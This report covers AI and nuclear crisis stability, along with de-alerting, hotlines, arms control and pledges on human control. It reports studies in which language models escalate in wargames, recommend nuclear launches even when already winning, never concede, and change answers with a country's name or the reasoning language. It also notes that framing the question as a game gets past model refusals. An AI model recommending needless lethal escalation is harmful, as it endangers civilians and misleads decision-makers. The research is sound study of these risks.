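Payne measured his deadlines in turns, not minutes, and a model could reason as much on the last turn as on the first. The games therefore show what a player does when it is losing and will soon have no further chance to recover, not how well a model or a person decides with less time to think. A president who relies on silo-based missiles would face both problems in a missile alert.

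### Schelling's problem, with models

The first-strike scenario resembles Schelling's game of mutual fear. Payne told each side that the other was preparing a huge surprise attack, that hesitating meant total annihilation, and that it could succeed only by taking decisive nuclear action. A player who believed all this would be far above the threshold at which Schelling's players attack.

Gemini launched an all-out attack on GPT-5.2 on turn 4 because it thought it was losing its chance to strike first. In a game against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions. It noted that its intelligence on the enemy had large gaps, and that acting on a mistaken report could start the war it was trying to prevent. On turn 4 it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and de-escalated again. It later built up pressure on Gemini and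 won.

The two models reacted very differently to the same warning, mainly because Claude doubted it. A model's response to a reported attack can therefore depend on whether it questions the report, as Petrov's response did. But a single game is not enough to show that Claude would usually doubt such a warning, and in other scenarios it recognised that it was in a dangerous spiral and escalated anyway.

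### Why did no model give ground?

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. In about 650 choices, no model picked one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models chose was to move all forces back to where they had started, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that the models may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

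The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation, since we'd expect anyone trying to win under them to refuse to concede. A side gained territory by acting more forcefully than its opponent, and territory decided who won. Deaths didn't count against either side. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a state could attack its enemy's cities and still win. Payne also warned the players repeatedly in their instructions about the dangers of looking weak.

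The rules didn't force the models to escalate, though. When GPT-5.2 played the alliance scenario against itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, they escalated to threats against cities and the game ended in 16 turns. The outcome must also have depended on which models were playing.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the cause is partly the models' training data. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them, and usually keep their doubts private. Public documents would therefore train a model mostly on the exaggerated claims.

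Payne instead tries to explain GPT-5.2's restraint. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and raters may prefer peaceful ones. He thinks this made GPT-5.2 strongly reluctant to escalate, but that imminent defeat could overcome this reluctance. Both theories are plausible, but no one has tested either directly, because outsiders can't retrain these models on different material and see what changes. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a game that League and Dawson ran between two nuclear-armed AI players with a border dispute, and concludes that we don't know where AI escalation comes from.

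### Do later models behave differently?

Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested. Later studies do not show a steady trend towards restraint or aggression, partly because they were designed to answer different questions.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models, including some newer versions of Claude and Gemini. Each model advised a state with nuclear weapons on the last move of a ten-round contest against a state without any. Touchent had already written the first nine rounds. A nuclear launch would win immediately with no risk of retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. The table shows how often five of the models recommended launching when Touchent asked in English. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

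| | Losing badly | Evenly matched | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, the model's side would have won without a launch, so launching would kill people to remove a risk that hardly existed. Opus and Sonnet, two models from the same company and generation, gave very different answers in this situation. Giving Sonnet the instructions in Japanese cut its launch rate here from 40 percent to zero, and its reasoning began to include references to moral costs and millions of lives.

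Touchent then kept the instructions in English and varied only the language in which Sonnet had to reason. Sonnet recommended launching 93 percent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. The rate had been 40 percent before Touchent added an explicit order to write out the analysis in English, so an instruction that did not mention war more than doubled it.

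*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and put every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

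The models chose a nuclear option between 8 percent of the time (ERNIE, from China's Baidu) and 23 percent of the time (GLM, also Chinese), and nearly all of these choices were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But Claude refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than most of the other models.

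Jensen and colleagues also found that models often answer the same escalation question differently, which an official who asked only once could not notice. A model's five answers to an identical question all agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Which country the models advised mattered more than how the question was worded. On average, they picked nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Telling GPT-5.2 that its state's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response raised its rate by only about four percentage points. This is weak evidence that frightening language alone didn't cause its change in behavior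 in Payne's games, though answering a multiple-choice question differs greatly from playing through a 20-turn crisis.

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies. It recommended a launch in every English run of Touchent's game, never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's, and recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its benchmark answers. The results depend so heavily on what the researcher asks that no single figure from one study can establish how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

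The evidence on the newest models is much thinner. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test from November 2026, in which a blogger asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would also kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The larger Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern. The test involved a different kind of decision and doesn't show whether newer models are less likely to escalate to nuclear war. But it suggests that changing a country's name can still change a model's answer, and that models in the same family can still disagree.

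### How people react to automated threats

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked whether a nuclear threat is more convincing when a machine would carry it out. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack on Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its troops. Some participants read that Vladimir Putin had ordered his forces to carry out the threat. Others read that he had switched on an AI system that would launch automatically if Russian early warning detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirmed the threat in both versions.

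They ran the experiment three times, with two groups of the British public and one of members of Parliament. Compared with the ordinary threat, the automated threat had these effects:

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made Russian nuclear use seem more likely if NATO intervened | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No (about 39% either way) |
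| Reduced support for intervening | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by 9 points |
| Made accidental nuclear use seem more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

In 2023, participants in the automated group also read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this line from the later versions because it might have exaggerated the effect. There were too few MPs to divide into groups, so each MP read both threats, in random order.

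The MPs thought Russia was equally likely to carry out either threat, but they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in charge, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The result may also be partly chance, since 117 people is a small sample.

The experiment suggests that leaders could have a reason to automate nuclear weapons that is unrelated to surviving an attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz contrast this motive with that of Perimeter, which they regard as fundamentally defensive. An automated threat is a form of brinkmanship because it works by taking some control away from the person making it.

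But the survey measured only whether the threat made people back down. Participants could say how far they supported intervening, and couldn't choose to attack Russia's missiles before the system fired them. In Schelling's game, a player who thinks its opponent has become more likely to attack may strike first, so the 13-point rise in perceived accident risk could also make a first strike more likely.

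### People in wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, describes a game set in a future conflict in East Asia in which the armed forces relied heavily on AI and autonomous weapons. Players commanded these forces and could decide how much freedom to give their machines. Some gave their systems more autonomy to signal resolve. The speed of the automated forces also led to unintended escalation.

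RAND's exploratory game is direct evidence that people can use automation for brinkmanship without being prompted. It is much weaker evidence of how often fast machines would cause a war. RAND didn't run a matching game in which the same players commanded slower forces, so we can't tell how much of the escalation would have happened anyway.

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They varied whether a team had a secret cyber weapon against the other side's nuclear command network, and whether its own network was vulnerable to one. The researchers found no immediate push towards a nuclear first strike among the vulnerable teams, although many strategists would expect a team that feared losing control of its nuclear weapons to use them early. Players with a cyber weapon were the bigger worry, because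 they became overconfident and attacked the other side's forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams were somewhat more inclined to automate their nuclear forces or let subordinates decide when to launch.

These results partly contradict the theory of mutual fear, since the frightened teams mostly didn't preempt. They better fit the danger described in the previous section, that a state may overestimate its ability to disarm an enemy. The tendency to automate also matters, because it could make one side's vulnerability increase the risk of accidental launch for everyone.

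### How much carries over to a real crisis?

Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI models provide evidence about models, not about people. Wargames exist to study human judgement, and an analyst can ask the players afterwards why they acted as they did. A model can also produce an explanation, but there is less reason to trust it. This is a strong objection to using Payne's games to predict what a president would do, but not to using them to find out what a president's software might recommend.

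Role-play is a problem even for that purpose. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model that launches a strike in this setting may be treating it as a game, as many people would. The refusals are only partly reassuring, because an official who wanted an answer could get around them the same way, and military software might come with instructions that make refusal less likely.

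The stakes were also invented. The models had nothing to lose, but neither did the human players or the British MPs, so this doesn't explain why models and people might differ. Payne suspects that fear is part of the difference. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened in 1962, and he thinks a model that has only read about nuclear war may not share the horror that helps to restrain people. He may be right, but his games can't test this because no people played them. Experienced officials given the same instructions and the same rules for winning might also have escalated to nuclear strikes. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with their models' answers, and they recommend that future researchers collect some.

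In Payne's games, a model's choice took effect at once, but real governments are more likely to use models as advisers. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader can reject a bad recommendation, so the rates in these studies overstate how often a model's aggression would become action. They may understate a model's influence in other ways. A leader who sees one recommendation doesn't learn that the same software might have produced a different one a minute later, and a model can narrow the leader's choice by leaving out a concession. Experiments on automation bias suggest that some leaders might also follow wrong advice.

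Armed forces might also use language models to run their wargames. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that the same model can then both choose a player's actions and determine their results. If the model tends to portray threats as effective, players who make threats will succeed, and planners may take this as evidence that threats work in real crises. Payne largely avoided this problem by using fixed rules to resolve each turn, though those rules rewarded escalation. Matlin argues that, for now, officials should use open-ended games to expose the faults of AI advisers, but should not base plans or crisis decisions on games run with language models unless someone has made an auditable case that they are safe for that use.

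## How can states gain time to decide?

Keeping language models out of crisis planning would remove one source of bad advice, but it wouldn't give leaders more time to think. Other measures might lower the gain from striking first, reduce false alarms, add time to decide, or make each side's intentions clearer. Some help in one of these ways but do harm in another.

### What a state can do alone

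Forces that can survive an attack probably help most, because they reduce what an enemy gains by striking first and allow their owner to wait until after impact to respond. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, with one always at sea. Its government has long said that the submarine on patrol would need several days' notice to fire. Each prime minister also writes sealed instructions for the commander, in case an attack destroys the government. A British leader who heard that missiles were coming could therefore wait to see whether they were real. But Britain relies on a single hidden submarine, so it would lose most of this advantage if an enemy learned to track it.

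The United States has many more submarines, but it also keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles under attack. A president could drop that option without negotiating or dismantling any missiles. The main objection is that an enemy who was sure the Americans would wait might be tempted to attack the silos. There are about 450 silos, 50 of them empty, and under the New START treaty each missile carried one warhead. An attacker that aimed two warheads at every silo would use 900 warheads to destroy 400, and the American submarines could still retaliate, so the temptation seems weak. It would be stronger if the United States put three warheads on each missile, because the same attack could then destroy 1,200 warheads.

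A state can also lower its alert level by making its missiles slower to fire, for example by storing the warheads separately. This adds hours to a launch, so a false alarm could no longer lead to one within minutes. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert. Within ten days, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the Soviet Union would take about 500 missiles off alert. Neither waited for a treaty, but this was a fairly easy case because relations were good and the American missiles were already due for retirement.

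Critics of lower alert levels worry that governments might race to restore their forces in a crisis, much as the armies of 1914 raced to mobilise. Both sides would want their missiles ready again, and whichever finished first could attack while the other's were still unusable.

The danger of this race depends on each side's forces. Suppose each side has 400 single-warhead missiles in silos and needs 24 hours to return them all to alert at a steady rate. A side with a six-hour head start would have 100 ready when the other had none. Using two warheads per silo, it could destroy at most 50 of the other side's 400 missiles. If its missiles carried three warheads each, that side could destroy 150. In both cases most of the victim's missiles would survive, along with any submarines at sea. But if the victim had only 50 missiles and no submarines, the same head start could be enough to disarm it.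 Lower alert is therefore safest for states that already have survivable forces.

Podvig instead proposes lowering alert levels in ways the other side can't verify. Neither government would then know when its rival's missiles were unusable, so neither could plan to take advantage. The drawback is that the lower alert levels wouldn't reassure either government.

Requiring officers to have a second, independent source before they report an attack would reduce false alarms, but it can take a lot of time. Waiting for the northern radars uses up half of a land-based missile's flight time, and in the earlier example, sending and carrying out an order would take the rest. A president who insisted on radar confirmation would in effect have given up launching under attack. A second set of satellites with a different kind of sensor would avoid most of this delay but would be expensive. The sources'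 software should be independent too, so officers need to be able to read at least one source without the program that interprets the others.

Governments can also look for faults before a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, led one in the early 1990s. At the time, the crew of an American missile submarine could physically fire its missiles without a code from outside, and the navy added a lock after the review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that new reviews are needed because of AI, since earlier reviewers assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can show whether they do. A state can hold a review without other states' agreement,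 but governments usually keep the findings secret, so it does little to reassure a rival.

### Hotlines, notices and shared data

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the following year. President Johnson used it during the Six-Day War in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. He told Moscow that the American carrier aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet officers who saw the aircraft might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

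The link still exists in a modernised form, but a hotline is useful only if people are willing to use it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in March 2022, yet Pakistan complained that India had not promptly told it about the missile India fired by accident. In May 2025 the two armies' operations directors agreed by telephone to end several days of fighting.

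China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese statement gave few details.

A call is less useful during a missile alert, because a government that had launched an attack would also deny it. The caller would need to give information the other side could check, such as the launch site and direction of a research rocket.

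Advance notice of a missile launch can give states more time to decide without a call. Since 1988 the United States and Russia have had an agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The agreement doesn't depend on New START, and when Russia suspended its part in that treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices. China gave the United States some advance notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice.

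In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries asked all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. Sputnik's *美國及另外40國呼籲對發射彈道導彈進行提前通報* (2026) reports that each notice would include the missile class, planned time, launch area and direction. Britain, France and the United States were the only nuclear-armed states to sign. Russia's foreign ministry rejected the appeal as unsound, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

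Launch notices make unannounced launches look more suspicious. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless launches for every attack. Without notices, a launch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack. If states announce 99 percent of the harmless launches and attackers announce nothing, only ten harmless launches go unannounced, so an unannounced launch has a 1 in 11 chance of being an attack. Leaders are still better off, because they have far fewer launches to worry about. But it becomes more important that every notice reaches the radar crews. In 1995, Norway's notice did not reach them.

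Agreements about military incidents are meant to prevent alarming behaviour. A 1972 agreement forbids American and Soviet (now Russian) ships to simulate attacks on each other, and set up regular meetings where naval officers could discuss complaints. It helped limit clashes during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when large fleets from both countries shadowed each other in the Mediterranean. The agreement is still in force but has not ended risky encounters. In 2016, Russian jets repeatedly flew very close to an American destroyer in the Baltic. Similar rules could set a minimum distance between swarms of armed drones, which would give people more time to intervene if one swarm's software misread the other.

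Sharing warning data helps a rival see that it is not under attack. Schelling argued that a state can gain by improving its enemy's warning. At the end of 1999, when people feared that computers would fail at the change of date, Russian officers sat beside Americans at a centre in Colorado and watched American warning data. The centre detected Russian short-range missiles fired at Chechnya, and nobody mistook them for something worse. The next year the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. The temporary centre shows that rivals can share warning data, though it ran for only a few weeks, when relations were fairly good.

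### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. *After New START* (2026) argues that its inspections and data exchanges mattered as much as the caps, partly because notifications reduced uncertainty about routine military movements. Much of this had already ended, since inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

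In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign that he replied before the deadline. A week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*). Neither country is legally bound to respect the limits or to let the other verify that it does.

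When the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they repeated that a nuclear war can't be won and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet for early three-way negotiations on nuclear disarmament (RT's *Рябков* (2026)).

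Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The limit on adding warheads would help more in a crisis, because silos become more rewarding targets when each missile inside carries more warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, gave the Senate a different reason to keep the treaty's limits informally. She warned that without them the United States could face a rapid Russian effort to load extra warheads while it was also responding to China's build-up (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

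### What governments have promised about AI

Governments have made several commitments about human control, and they differ in what they cover.

| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning, intelligence and advice |
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out that decision | Which actions count as critical |
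| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Whole nuclear command systems, including any AI in them | How much time or information people must have; the resolution isn't binding |
| United States and China, November 2026, by an American account | Military decisions that use AI | How it would work |
| UN talks in Geneva, November 2026 | Autonomous weapons | Whether the rules will be binding |

In the 2024 statement, China and the United States agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording allows AI to influence launch decisions, though some people describe it as keeping AI out of them. A president could follow an AI system's advice completely and still comply. Scharre and Depp call the statement a valuable first step with much work left to do.

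Britain, France and the United States have made a broader promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. "Informing" could include early warning. Human control wouldn't rule out AI in a warning system either, but it should at least mean that a person checks the warning before it reaches the leader.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, went further than the 2024 statement. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they would ensure this. It also warned that AI could shorten the time for action and response, which the earlier statement does not mention.

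The Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). All the nuclear-weapon states either opposed it or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). The vote therefore shows wide support for human control of nuclear weapons among countries that don't have them. Britain, France and the United States had already promised not to let machines launch their nuclear weapons, so a vote against the resolution isn't evidence that a country wants to allow this.

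A second resolution, on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted against it too, objecting that it could lead to "a global governance regime" for AI (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first such meeting under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

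Two more commitments came in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). These commitments would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but they rest on a television interview. Neither government has explained how they would work, and "major" could mean almost anything (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

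In the same week, governments meeting in Geneva committed to developing rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Because of American and Russian opposition, they did not settle whether the rules will be legally binding. Such rules could reduce the danger of drone swarms triggering each other, but they would not necessarily cover the software that warns a president of an incoming attack.

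### What a human decision requires

Two hypothetical presidents each receive a warning of attack. One has ten minutes, can speak to officers who have seen the raw radar data, and can ask why they doubt the software. The other has ninety seconds and a screen showing a 97 percent chance of attack. A person makes the decision in both cases, so both governments have kept the 2024 promise. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly argues that it isn't clear what human control means when leaders rely on AI assessments or have to use AI to keep up.

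The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. These might include a minimum time between a warning and any order to launch, and a report from officers who had worked without the warning software. Governments could also specify what happens if the leader does nothing. A leader who is unsure can wait if missiles launch only when someone orders it. But if officers have standing instructions to fire when they hear nothing, the leader has to act in time to stop them.

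A minimum time for deciding would conflict with launching under attack when the warning was very short. A government that promised its leader ten minutes could not keep that promise and still launch before a submarine missile landed in ten. To keep it, the government would have to accept that it might lose some of its forces, so the promise would mean little unless other forces could survive the attack.

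### How could anyone check?

It is harder for inspectors to tell what a program does than to count missiles. A state could show them one version and install another within minutes of their leaving. Reading the code of a neural network, software that learns from examples, would not reveal how it would respond to an attack that wasn't among those examples. The state also has good reason to withhold the code, since an inspector who learned how the software recognises missiles could help an enemy fool it. Garcia warns in *AI in military decision-making* that secrecy about military AI makes it impossible for other states to assess intentions and leads them to assume the worst.

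Technical tools could help a little. A government could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of a program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later use it to check whether a computer still held the same program. But they wouldn't know how the program would behave in a crisis, or whether the government was actually relying on a different computer.

It would be easier to check the equipment and procedures around the software.

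| What to check | How | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Whether warheads are stored away from missiles | Inspections at short notice | That a launch would take hours |
| Whether two people must act by hand to launch | A demonstration on the real equipment | That software can't launch that weapon by itself |
| How long leaders get to decide in exercises | Observers, or shared records | Whether faster warning gives them more time |
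| How software handles past false alarms | A joint test on agreed data | Whether it would catch known errors |

None of these checks is perfect. A government could stage an exercise for observers, and software that passed a test on the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 might fail on a new kind of false alarm. Storing warheads separately from missiles seems the most dependable check. Inspectors are used to examining missiles, and crews would still have to move the warheads to the missiles, however quickly the software worked.

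### The case against tight limits

Limits on AI could also make leaders worse informed. Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. A ban on AI in early warning might prevent quicker checks that could expose a false alarm. These are good arguments against a complete ban, but few of the proposals above amount to one. Resolution 80/23 allows AI in nuclear command as long as people oversee it. Messmer proposes extending the 2024 promise to every nuclear-armed state, which would still allow AI in early warning.

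A more difficult objection is that a limit nobody can verify may expose the side that honours it. In the earlier example of two states racing to be faster, a state's decision time fell from eight minutes to minus two when it held back while its rival invested. An unverified promise not to speed up would be very risky for a government in that position, but less risky for one that can ride out an attack.

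A government worried about falling behind could accept limits on its launch equipment and alert levels rather than on the software that interprets its sensors. It would still get better warning of an attack, and a software mistake could not lead to a launch for several hours. This would suit the United States, which could rely on its submarines in the meantime. North Korea would be much harder to persuade, because its missiles might not survive that long.
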